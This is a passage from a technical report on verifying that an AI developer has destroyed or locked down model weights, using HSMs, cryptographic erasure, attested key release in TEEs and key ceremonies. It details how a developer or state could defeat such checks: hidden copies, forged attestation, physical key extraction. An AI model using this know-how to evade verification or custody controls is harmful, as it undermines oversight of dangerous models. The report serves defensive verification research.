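The protection covers s but not the messages decrypted with it. If the message is the data key for a model's weights, whoever receives it after one decryption can copy it. Destroying the shares then no longer shows that copies of the weights encrypted under that data key are unreadable. Threshold signing doesn't have this weakness, because a signature on one file doesn't help anyone sign another.

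### Apple's Cloud Key Vault

Apple went unusually far in locking itself out of its own system. Krstić (2016), then Apple's head of security engineering, explained in the talk *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* how an iPhone owner who has lost every device can recover saved passwords with the iCloud account password and a short code, usually the phone's passcode. If Apple just stored the saved passwords encrypted under that code, anyone with access to its servers could try all million six-digit codes.

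To prevent this, the phone creates a random "escrow key" that protects the saved passwords. It puts this key in a record with a value for checking the user's code and a limit on wrong guesses. It encrypts the record so that only a group of five HSMs at Apple can open it, then sends it to Apple. To recover the key, the user's new phone proves to the HSMs, without sending the code, that the user knows it.

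Each of the five HSMs keeps its own count of failed attempts, and recovery proceeds only if a majority agrees. Without the vote, an attacker who isolated the five units could make ten guesses on each, 50 in total. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, a user who fails several times must call Apple Support to get more attempts, and after the tenth failure the HSMs destroy the record. An attacker with ten guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

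All of this depends on the program the HSMs run, and Apple could have used a set of administrator smart cards to sign a new program without the limit. Krstić said that Apple created the cards in a ceremony, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and gave them to three separate parts of the company, which kept them in different safes. Before the HSMs went into service, representatives of all three met, compared the serial numbers on the bags and cards, attested that no other cards existed, and put the cards through a blender. They then attested that nobody had used the cards to sign any other program the HSMs would accept, and that they knew of no other way to load one. Apple adds that any attempt to change the firmware or reach the private key makes the HSMs delete the key. Affected users then get a message that their record is gone and can enrol again.

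Outsiders cannot confirm much of this. A user could test the ten-attempt limit on their own account, but that would not show that the limit applies to everyone. In Krstić's account, everyone who witnessed what happened to the cards worked for Apple. Google and WhatsApp at least let NCC Group examine their systems, and in 2026 Meta promised to publish evidence of how it deploys each new group of HSMs, which it deploys only every few years.

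### Does the vault show that escrow is safe?

Apple's Black Hat talk reopened an argument about whether companies could safely keep a spare key for the police. *Apple at BlackHat* (Tait, 2016) claimed that Apple had built a valuable key that works but that neither hackers nor insiders can steal or misuse, something Apple and privacy advocates had for years called impossible.

Specter (2016) replied on behalf of 15 security researchers, in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences*, that Apple had destroyed the keys it used to program the HSMs. A vault for the police would need another set of keys to authorise each request from agencies in more than a hundred countries, and frequent use makes keys much more likely to be stolen or misused. Bellovin (2016), in *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?*, agreed that cards in regular use are harder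 to protect than cards destroyed in a blender. He also doubted that the HSMs were secure, because they run complicated software and Apple might never learn of a flaw that let someone take the secrets.

In *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access*, Tait (2016) answered that destroying the cards only stops Apple from changing the program. The private key that opens the records stays inside the HSMs until Apple decommissions them. He proposed a version for police that splits the key among several organisations, each with a log that nobody can erase, so that no single organisation could decrypt a phone alone or in secret.

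Tait was right about the private key, and his point matters for AI because a developer that destroys its administrator cards limits how it can use a weight-decryption key but does not destroy the key. Specter's strongest objection, the volume of requests, applies less to a shelved model, whose key might be needed once or never. Bellovin's doubt about the hardware applies just as much to a shelved model.

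### Ceremonies with witnesses

If a key's history matters, someone has to watch the key from the start. The internet's naming system is a well-established example. Each signature that protects the list of top-level domains, such as .com and .org, depends on a single root key in an HSM. About four times a year, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which manages the list, holds a ceremony to sign the working keys for the next three months, with representatives of the internet community present. It publishes materials from past ceremonies, so anyone can check that the steps match the script. The root key continues to exist throughout, and the ceremonies show only that its keepers used it as they were supposed to.

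Professional auditors, rather than the public, check certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, require independent audits, which cover how an authority creates, stores and destroys its keys. An auditor commonly watches an authority create its root key, either in person or on a recording. The public sees the auditor's report, which is less convincing than watching. But this arrangement makes it easier for a company to protect its secrets, so it may also suit an AI developer.

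The developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash had to show that a secret no longer existed. Zcash's privacy system relies on a set of public numbers, and anyone who knew the secret values used to make them could forge proofs. A small group of participants in different places each contributed a secret piece and were then supposed to destroy it. Forgery would have required every piece, so the system is safe if at least one participant was honest and had an uncompromised machine. As in the cryptographers' election, one missing part is enough to prevent recovery of the secret. Doussot and colleagues report that three rehearsals uncovered problems in time to fix them, that a journalist witnessed part of the ceremony, and that organisers recorded it on video.

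The reviewers' advice to WhatsApp would suit an AI developer well. They recommended including people who had not built the system, opening the HSM packaging during the ceremony, and writing a detailed script for the person in charge to read out. They also found that WhatsApp's internal instructions required three of five card holders to act together, but the setup script required only one of one, a contradiction that a verifier might easily have missed. A witness therefore needs to see the settings on the device as well as the document that describes them.

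### An AI developer's own secrets

A hardware security module (HSM) is most useful for weights that nobody is running. The training cluster can encrypt each checkpoint under a new data key, wrap that key with the HSM's public key and erase the unwrapped key. If the verifier attended the creation of the wrapping key, and the HSM's log shows no decryptions since, the verifier has good evidence that nobody has used the HSM to decrypt the archived copies. This does not rule out the cluster having kept a copy of the data key or the weights, since it had both in memory.

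The HSM helps less with the 1,000 serving machines in the example, because the data key has to leave the HSM at least once before they can run the model. After that, destroying the wrapping key makes a copy of the weights unreadable only if nobody kept its data key.

Release-signing keys, which approve the software or models that production machines will run, are a better fit for threshold schemes. If the machines accept only releases signed by five of nine holders, the developer cannot put a withdrawn model back into service without a signature from the auditor or the regulator. But the machines have to check signatures against the right public key, and the developer probably controls the machines. Google's vault had the same limit, and Hemmel and colleagues excluded malicious Android updates from their review because Google already holds the keys that sign them. The scheme would be convincing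 only if the verifier's public key were in hardware the developer cannot alter.

Credentials that disable safeguards, such as administrator passwords, are easy to revoke and just as easy to reissue. A verifier should therefore ask who can create new ones, and require several parties to approve and log each one. Apple's solution of destroying the cards would work too, but then nobody could fix a failed safeguard, and AI developers change their safeguards often. Neither approach helps much if the developer also has readable weights, since it could copy them to another machine and run the model there without any safeguards.

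## Erasing weights by destroying their encryption key

If a hardware security module (HSM) holds the only copy of an encryption key, a developer can destroy the key to make every copy of a model encrypted with it unreadable. The developer doesn't need to find the files. This method, called cryptographic erasure, works only on copies that the developer encrypted properly, and frontier weights are unencrypted much of the time.

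### Two layers of keys

The data key and the wrapping key work together as follows.

1. Before the training cluster saves a checkpoint, it asks the HSM for a data key. The HSM generates 32 random bytes and returns them twice, once in readable form and once encrypted under the wrapping key, which never leaves the HSM.
2. The cluster encrypts the checkpoint with the readable data key, using AES-256, and then erases that key from its memory.
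3. It stores the encrypted checkpoint together with the encrypted data key, which takes up 40 bytes in a common format.
4. To open the checkpoint later, a machine sends those 40 bytes to the HSM, which returns the data key if the machine has permission.
5. To erase the checkpoint, the operator destroys the wrapping key. The HSM can then no longer decrypt the 40 bytes, so nobody can get the data key or the weights.

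The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, and stores both encrypted files. Someone with the wrapping key can decrypt the data key and then use it to decrypt the weights. Without the wrapping key, neither file can be decrypted from what is stored.

In the running example, each of the four stored copies has its own data key, and a single wrapping key protects all four. Destroying the wrapping key makes all 4 TB unreadable at once. It does the same to the 90 daily checkpoints, if the developer encrypted those too, and to a forgotten backup tape in another city, without anyone having to find the tape.

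If one wrapping key protects every model a developer owns, destroying it would erase all of them, and the developer will understandably refuse. The developer must therefore plan early and give each model that might need erasing its own wrapping key.

The verifier also has to confirm that the four files depend on the key in the HSM, because ciphertext looks the same whichever key produced it. The developer might have encrypted the copy in the second office under another key that it intends to keep. One check is for the developer to give the verifier a hash of every 1-megabyte block of the weights. The verifier then picks random blocks from each stored file, and the HSM decrypts them and reports whether the hashes match. If a fraction f of the blocks would fail, the chance that m random blocks all pass is (1 − f)^m, which is about 0.7 percent for f = 1 percent and m = 500. With suitable software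 in the HSM, the verifier does not need to see any of the weights.

### The NIST standard

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual American reference on wiping storage. This second revision replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST defines sanitization as making access to data on a storage medium infeasible "for a given level of effort". According to Cyber Compliance Watch, a site that summarises such standards, the revision has three grades of sanitization. Clearing overwrites the storage that users can reach, purging should withstand a laboratory attack, and destroying means shredding or burning the medium. Cryptographic erasure counts as purging.

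The 2014 edition set out in some detail when an organisation could rely on the method:

- The organisation encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it. If it switched encryption on later without wiping the medium first, or does not know whether it did, it should not use the method.
- It knows where the key is stored, including any wrapping key, and can wipe that place.
- It can account for every copy of the key. If someone has backed up the key or placed it in escrow, the organisation needs a high level of confidence in how they kept it.
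- If it lacks that confidence, it should combine cryptographic erasure with another method.

These conditions follow from how the method works, so a verifier should insist on them whichever edition a contract cites.

The 2014 edition also listed what a device's maker should document: how the device generates keys, which cipher and key length it uses, which layer of key it destroys and by what technique, which areas of storage the encryption covers, and whether anyone can export a key or load one from outside. For each item it wipes, the organisation fills in a certificate with the serial number, the method, the tool, how it checked the result, and the name and signature of whoever did the work. The new revision (NIST, 2025) lists guidelines on establishing trust in a vendor's implementation among its changes. It also introduced "logical sanitization" to account for settings such as the cloud.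 That suits the developer's backup with a cloud provider, because the developer has no physical access to the provider's disks.

NIST wrote this guidance for an organisation that wants its own data gone. Its conditions concern what the organisation knows about itself, and one of the organisation's own employees signs the certificate. When the developer is under suspicion, the certificate is no better evidence than the developer's promise. The verifier has to replace it with evidence from elsewhere, for example by getting a key attestation from an independent HSM maker and being present when the key is created and destroyed.

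### The conditions applied to frontier weights

Destroying the key erases only the copies that were encrypted with it, so encryption needs to start with the first checkpoint. Suppose a developer saved a checkpoint every day of a 90-day training run but turned on encryption only on day 81. Its storage would already hold 80 readable checkpoints. From the last of these, it could repeat the final ten days and recover the model with a ninth of the original computing, or about $11 million if the whole run cost $100 million. Encrypting the old files in place may not remove the readable data, since solid-state drives write new data to fresh cells and clear the old ones later. An HSM log with a new data key for every day of the run would be good evidence that the cluster encrypted something each day, but the cluster could also have saved a second, unencrypted file.

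Destroying the wrapping key erases the weights only if no readable copy exists in training, conversion or serving. Developers can't fully meet this condition with ordinary hardware, because the chips need readable weights to train and run the model. Between training and serving, engineers usually convert the final checkpoint, joining pieces from many GPUs into one set of files and often compressing the weights. The conversion program reads decrypted weights and may write its results to an unencrypted temporary disk. A crash can also leave part of a machine's memory in a file. Destroying the key doesn't erase any of these copies, and verifying the serving machines requires a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that each has overwritten its memory.

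**No backup of the wrapping key or the data keys may remain.** Any HSM in the group could restore the wrapping key from an encrypted backup, so the verifier has to see every device delete both that key and the master key that opens its backups. Cloud key services commonly wait days or weeks before deleting a key, and the customer can cancel the deletion during that time. Data keys are more exposed, since a serving machine may store one to restart quickly. A dishonest developer could also encrypt a copy of a data key under another wrapping key that it keeps. The stored weights would still pass the random-block test, and the developer could still decrypt them after the ceremony.

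**Sound randomness.** A 32-byte key is secure only if it was chosen unpredictably. In 2008 a researcher discovered that a faulty edit to the encryption software in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had left only about 32,000 possible keys of each common type and size, few enough for a laptop to try almost instantly. A dishonest HSM maker could create the same weakness on purpose by having the device calculate its "random" keys from a seed that the maker knows. These keys would pass any statistical test. One remedy is for the verifier to supply its own random number b, which the device hashes with its internal number a to form the key. The developer could then predict the key only if it knew both numbers.

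### Why one earlier copy is enough

Destroying the encryption key does not erase unencrypted copies of the weights. If a researcher saved one to a portable drive before the key was destroyed, the developer can still run it.

The verifier cannot learn about such a copy from the ceremony. Call H the possibility that the developer has a hidden readable copy, and E everything the verifier sees: a genuine HSM, a clean log, the destruction of the key. A developer with a hidden copy would put on exactly the same ceremony as an honest one, so P(E | H) = P(E | not H), and Bayes' rule gives

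P(H | E) = P(H)

A verifier that thought there was a 10 percent chance of a hidden copy before the key was destroyed should still think so afterwards. Only evidence about the period when the weights were readable, such as which software handled them and what left the building, could change this estimate.

The key-destruction ceremony removes the risk that someone will later restore the model from an encrypted copy, including copies the developer has lost track of. That may be most of the risk for a company that intends to keep its word but has untidy backups. A regulator dealing with such a company could reasonably accept cryptographic erasure as strong evidence about the stored copies, but a rival state would get much less assurance from it.

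### When the encryption weakens

Cryptographic erasure leaves the ciphertext in place. Anyone with a copy can keep it and wait for a better attack, and the "level of effort" in NIST's definition may fall in the meantime. How far it could fall depends on the kind of encryption the attacker has to break.

The weights themselves are encrypted symmetrically, meaning the same secret key encrypts and decrypts them. A billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try every AES-256 key. A large quantum computer could in principle cut the search to roughly 2^128 steps, which is still infeasible. According to daily.dev's summary of an essay by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, symmetric encryption remains safe even with 128-bit keys.

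The data key may have weaker protection than the weights it encrypts. In the steps above, the HSM encrypted the data key with a symmetric wrapping key. But a training cluster can also encrypt it with the HSM's public key, so that the cluster doesn't have to contact the HSM for every checkpoint. Anyone may hold a public key such as gˢ, which completely determines the private key s. Only the difficulty of the calculation prevents people from working out s. If someone finds a practical way to do it, they can recreate a private key that the developer destroyed years earlier in front of witnesses. They can then decrypt the data key and use it to decrypt the weights, without attacking AES. A symmetric key has no public counterpart from which someone could calculate it.

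Elliptic-curve cryptography is a common choice for this job because its keys are short, but its long-term security has looked weaker lately. Valsorda's *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* describes a Google paper that sharply reduced the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break 256-bit elliptic curves. On some designs, the attack would take minutes. Nobody has built such a machine yet.

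### The December 2026 announcements

On 2 December 2026, US officials gave a second reason for concern, which did not depend on quantum computers alone. *Feds* (2026), a news story by Matishak and Martin in The Record, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It also told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, some widely used to secure websites and sign software. According to the story, the NSA did not claim that anyone had broken those methods, and it suggested larger versions of established ones,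 such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the companies said NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies named no affected scheme and did not mention symmetric encryption. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

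Steven Bellovin, who had earlier doubted the security of Apple's vault, wrote *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) before the companies' statement. Because the NSA had turned against some elliptic curves but still accepted RSA, he suspected that an AI system had found an attack good enough to threaten those curves but had made no progress against RSA. He presented this as speculation, and neither company has confirmed it.

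Anthropic had also published four papers on 30 November about structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. The companies say these results are unrelated to the weaknesses. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in far fewer steps as the problems grow. Twenty-one outside cryptographers found that, at the sizes used in ML-KEM, the algorithm would need more computing than known attacks. They still recommended combining methods with different mathematical foundations. NIST (2026) reviewed the papers and said it remained confident in its standards. Speaking of cryptography in general, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*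 that "it would be a miracle" if all of it survived AI's advances unscathed.

### What a verifier should change

The announcements give no reason to think that weights encrypted with AES-256 are now readable, but they do make it worth asking how the developer protected each data key, from the first checkpoint onwards. The safest protection is a symmetric wrapping key that never left the HSM. The connection that carried data keys to the cluster also matters, because someone may have recorded the traffic. If the developer needs a public-key method, it can derive the wrapping key from two secrets, one agreed with ML-KEM and one with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both.

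Moving to post-quantum cryptography doesn't protect an encrypted checkpoint and encrypted data key that someone copied before the move. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Both companies know more about the unpublished weaknesses than most verifiers would, so a verifier cannot judge whether either company could recalculate a destroyed elliptic-curve private key. The verifier should therefore not accept the key's destruction as proof of erasure.

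How long the encryption must last depends on the model. According to Bellovin, the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years. A general-purpose model loses its value much faster, because it becomes cheaper to rebuild every year. A model trained on unpublished pathogen data could remain dangerous for much longer. Especially for that model, the developer should destroy the key and also wipe every encrypted copy it can find, so that a later break in the encryption would expose only any missed copies.

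## Releasing weights only to attested software

Destroying a key doesn't erase the readable weights that the 1,000 serving machines held, and anyone with full control of one of those machines could have copied them from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a part of a processor that runs a program while keeping the machine's owner out of the program's memory. If only a program running in a TEE receives the decryption key, and that program cannot pass the weights on, the machine's operators never see a readable copy.

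### How a processor keeps its owner out

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. On a rented server, the cloud company's software can usually read the operating system's memory too. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the program's data before sending it to the separate memory chips, using a key that no software on the machine can read (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The server's owner can still start and stop the program and watch how often it uses its memory, but sees only ciphertext.

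Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects one application at a time, and developers had to write software specially for it. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so a company can move existing software into one fairly easily.

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, whose memory the processor's TEE doesn't cover. To protect it, NVIDIA has offered a "confidential computing" mode since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A GPU in this mode has its own identity key and encrypts its traffic with the protected virtual machine on the processor. A frontier model is too large for one TEE, so the protection has to extend to every GPU that holds part of the model. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), at IBM Research and Ohio State University, point out that customers can easily switch the mode on, but that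 proprietary components and undocumented functions make NVIDIA's security claims hard for outsiders to check.

A verifier also needs to know which program is inside the TEE. As the machine starts, the hardware keeps a running fingerprint, called a measurement, of everything it loads. The measurement R begins at a fixed value, and each new component c changes it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(c))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The components include the firmware, the operating system and the application. Changing any component or the loading order gives a different R. A dishonest operator can only add to R, not set it directly.

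The hardware then signs a report containing R, a step called remote attestation. The signing key is unique to that chip, and the manufacturer's certificates authenticate it, as they do for an HSM.

### From challenge to key

Suppose the encrypted weights are already on a serving machine, and a separate server called a key broker holds the data key K. The exchange runs as follows.

1. The parties agree which measurements the broker will accept.
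2. The serving program starts inside the TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program creates a new pair of transport keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The program asks for K. The broker sends back a challenge n, a random number that it will accept only once.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge and a hash of the public transport key. Each GPU that will hold weights supplies signed evidence about itself as well.
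5. The broker checks the signatures and follows the certificates back to the chip makers. It looks up whether a maker has revoked any of them, confirms that n is the number it just sent, and compares the measurement with the list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts K with the public transport key and sends it. The program recovers K and decrypts the weights inside the TEE. If anything fails, the broker sends no key.

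If pk is the public transport key, the report is Sign(R, n, H(pk)) and the broker replies with K encrypted under pk. Without n, an operator could record a report from the approved program and replay it later. Without H(pk), an operator could forward a genuine report but substitute its own transport key, and the broker would send K in a form the operator could read. The revocation check excludes chips whose keys are known to have leaked, and the broker should also refuse firmware with known flaws.

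Binding attestation evidence to a connection is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol for opening a secure connection to a TEE. The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none reliably stopped an attacker from showing a client evidence from a genuine server while diverting the client's data to a compromised one. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. The result may not carry over to key brokers, because sealing one key to a transport key named in the attestation report is a narrower task than protecting a whole connection. A verifier should still want the same kind of formal analysis for any broker it relies on.

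A developer that runs the broker can read K or add any program to the accepted list, so the protocol alone is not enough. When the developer is under suspicion, the verifier should run the broker, or the parties should split control of it so that the developer can't release K alone.

### What this adds to a promise

When ordinary machines received the data key, a verifier couldn't know what each one did with it. With attested release, the broker's log of up to 1,000 releases names the program that received the key each time, so the verifier can study that one program instead of 1,000 machines. If the program can't write readable weights to a disk or send them over a network, no operator could have copied them. When the developer withdraws the model, the broker stops releasing the key and the operators restart the machines, which leaves the encrypted files on the local disks unreadable.

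Attested release also reduces the number of organisations that have a copy of the weights, because a cloud partner can run the model without being able to read them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a similar arrangement for testing, in which a TEE runs only code that both sides have approved and neither side sees the other's sensitive data. A government laboratory might then evaluate a model without taking a copy, since the developer could not make the laboratory delete one.

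Attested release depends on the program having no export function. Imran Siddique, an executive at OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, warns in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that attestation identifies an expected program but doesn't establish that the program is safe. An approved application that can export weights can still do so inside a TEE. Useful features often allow this. A fine-tuning service saves a modified copy of the model, a crash report may contain part of the memory, and a remote login lets an engineer copy whatever the program can reach. An auditor has to look for all of these. Even without these features, the model's answers leave the TEE, so distillation remains possible.

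Attested release also doesn't cover copies made before the broker received the key. To rule those out, the developer would have to train and convert the model in attested software too, and that software would have to create K and never reveal it. Protecting a training cluster this way would be much more work than protecting a server that only answers questions.

### Knowing what the approved program does

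A measurement is only a hash, so nobody can tell from it what the program does. Someone has to read the source code, and developers will be reluctant to publish theirs because it may contain valuable techniques. Gloria Z thinks the weights themselves could probably stay private without hurting the audit, since they are just numbers that the program multiplies, but is less sure about the rest of a proprietary system. Auditing is easier if the protected machine runs very little software, with no remote login and no tool for installing more.

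Reading the source code helps only if the measured program was built from it. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and therefore the same measurement. Many build processes add details such as the time or the name of the machine, which change the measurement. As a fallback, a build service can sign a statement that it compiled a certain file from certain source code, but then the verifier has to trust the build service.

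The measurement must also cover the program's settings. If the serving program reads a debugging option from a file that the hardware doesn't measure, someone could set that option to write the weights to disk without changing the measurement. Gloria Z, who reports that an outside audit of WhatsApp's design heavily emphasized gaps of this kind, considers them perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

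A developer could also approve a special version of the software, run it briefly on one machine, and then remove it from the list of approved versions. To guard against this, approved versions can be recorded in a public append-only log, where nobody can delete or change an entry without others noticing. If the broker accepts only measurements that appear in the log, the special version leaves a permanent entry that an auditor can investigate. But the audit has to happen before the broker releases the key, because a developer needs to extract the weights only once.

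Finally, an attestation covers only one protected virtual machine, not the whole server, so the operator can run something else in another one next to it. Gloria Z estimates how much computation this could hide in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations a second. If 1 percent of that capacity went unreported, it would take about 100 days to perform 10^24 operations, a strict limit on training runs in a treaty proposed by MIRI. A second virtual machine doesn't threaten weights that it can't decrypt, but a developer that had kept an earlier copy could run that copy on the second machine while the first produced accurate reports.

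### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for attested release. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), WCM is meant for AI companies whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customers control. A contract alone can't stop a customer from copying the weights once they leave the company's data centre. WCM keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the company has approved.

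The manifest is a small file that identifies the weights and lists the acceptable program measurements and the required hardware evidence. Both the builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, sign it. The broker keeps its own record of which manifest is valid, so a customer can't substitute a more permissive one. The program must renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop serving the model and wipe its key.

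OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It also released a suite of 91 tests, all of which the reference software passes. Siddique calls this a self-test, not independent certification. The tests use made-up certificates instead of real ones from chip makers, and they don't check GPU signatures.

The public demonstration is even more limited. Siddique states that it runs the broker and the protected program as ordinary software on one computer, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. When he ran it, the broker released the key to a program with the approved measurement and refused it to one with a changed measurement. This confirms that the decision rule works as written, but the demonstration never loads weights or uses a TEE. He also cautions that the demonstration's code marking a key as wiped doesn't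 prove that a real machine has cleared it from memory. Anyone who wants assurance about the hardware has to test the machines they plan to use.

WCM assumes that the builder is honest and the customer may not be. When a developer promises to get rid of its own model, the builder is the suspect, and it had readable weights before it wrote the manifest. The double signature could still help if an auditor acted as custodian, because the developer could not approve a new serving program alone and the auditor would know about every release of the key. The standard is still a developer preview, and OPAQUE may change it before the first full version.

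### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in which outsiders can check, to a fair degree, that Apple doesn't keep data. PCC handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, Apple promises that the servers delete a user's data after sending the response, and that even Apple's administrators can't see it.

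Several parts of the design support that promise. The servers have no remote login and no general logging system, and only log entries of types Apple specified in advance can leave a server. Each server encrypts its data disk under random keys that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so a restart cryptographically erases the disk. Apple records the measurement of every software version in an append-only public log. The user's phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement appears in that log, so Apple can't use an unlisted version to read requests unless it defeats the attestation.

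Researchers can examine the published software, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes source code for some components, tools for running the software on a Mac, and rewards for finding flaws. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, calls the design exceptional and says it goes beyond most other cloud AI services. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so a bad version could run for weeks before any outsider could read it. That delay may be tolerable for user data, since the risk of later exposure gives Apple a strong reason to behave. It would be far too long for weights, because the developer would have its copy before anyone noticed.

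In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, on servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it does not rely on confidential computing alone there. It keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For the most sensitive components, it requires evidence that traces back to at least two independent vendors, so a dishonest employee at one vendor could not forge the evidence alone. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

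PCC's guarantees cover user data, not Apple's model weights. A user's phone starts with the only copy of a request and sends it only if the server passes a check. A verifier of model weights has nothing to withhold, because the developer had the weights first. PCC's design is therefore a good template for verifying a cloud partner or outside evaluator that receives weights later, but it offers much less assurance about the developer that trained them.

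### Attacks on the hardware

All these designs assume that the chips keep the operator out, but researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 that they might not. The table lists the main attacks.

| Attack | Affected products | Access needed | What failed | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX on older servers | Physical access | Secrecy of protected data | Outside the threat model |
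| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPU attestation | Physical access | Secrecy of protected data, including signing keys; trust in attestation | Outside the threat model; AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software; no physical access | Secrecy of protected memory; trust in attestation | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | Control of the server's software and one brief visit | On TDX, secrecy of protected memory and trust in attestation | Outside the threat model |

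Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the first two attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, while the TEE.fail attack reached the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that NVIDIA's GPUs are affected too, because a GPU's confidential mode relies on a protected virtual machine on the processor. Breaking the virtual machine therefore also undermines what the GPU reports. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

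Fabricked is worrying for cloud customers because it needs no access to the building. However, AMD has listed updates for three generations of its server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A verifier can deal with that kind of flaw by refusing reports from machines that lack the update. This doesn't work for DDRop because, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the weakness is in the hardware and the makers can't fix it with a simple software patch. The article also reports that the device used in the attack costs under $200.

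For a promise about weights, it makes little difference whether an attack exposes the memory or forges the attestation. Exposed memory gives the operator the weights directly. With a forged report, the broker sends the key to a program the operator controls, and the log shows an ordinary release. Pogorelec similarly notes that in WCM a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still inside the chip or has already been extracted.

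### When the suspect owns the machine

Intel and AMD have some reason to leave physical attacks out of scope. Their customers mostly worry about hackers and a cloud company's remote administrators, few of whom can open a server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes this argument, noting that the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks both require someone to install a device on the machine, which is harder in a tightly guarded data centre.

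The guards offer no protection if they work for the party under suspicion. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) lists rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker might get access. Under a treaty, the government that could compel access may itself want to keep the model. Gloria Z considers physical key extraction fairly easy for such an adversary, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

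The developer also needs to tamper with only one of its 1,000 serving machines. An inspector who opens 100 of them at random has a 10 percent chance of opening that one, and even then will find nothing if a technician has already removed the device.

Renting hardware from an independent cloud company makes cheating somewhat harder, because the developer would need the company's help to reach the hardware. But a cloud company may be a major investor in the developer or answer to the same government, and then a verifier should treat the two as one party. The chip maker's independence matters too, because anyone who controls the keys that certify chips can produce a valid report for a chip that doesn't exist. Gloria Z therefore thinks a treaty partner would probably not accept a system that depends entirely on vendors based in the other side's country. Requiring evidence from two vendors, as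 Apple does, helps only if the same government can't pressure both.

Revoking a leaked chip key stops only later releases of the weights. A developer that had already used the key to get them could run them without anyone's approval.

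## Hardware built to hold weights

TEEs offer little protection against an owner who opens the server, so several groups have proposed hardware that would keep weights inside even then, as an HSM does with a key. But a 1 TB model is about 30 billion times larger than a key and needs a powerful AI chip beside it to be useful, so the sealed hardware must store far more data and remove far more heat than an HSM.

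### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) lists the secure weight module (SWM) among the ten most important projects in AI security, based on interviews and a workshop with experts. An SWM would be a sealed device that stores a model and does all the computing needed to run it. The developer would load the weights after confirming by attestation that the module is genuine. After that, prompts would go in and answers would come out. The chip would have no general-purpose instructions that someone could misuse to copy the weights, and only fixed circuits would connect the weight store to the memory for prompts and answers.

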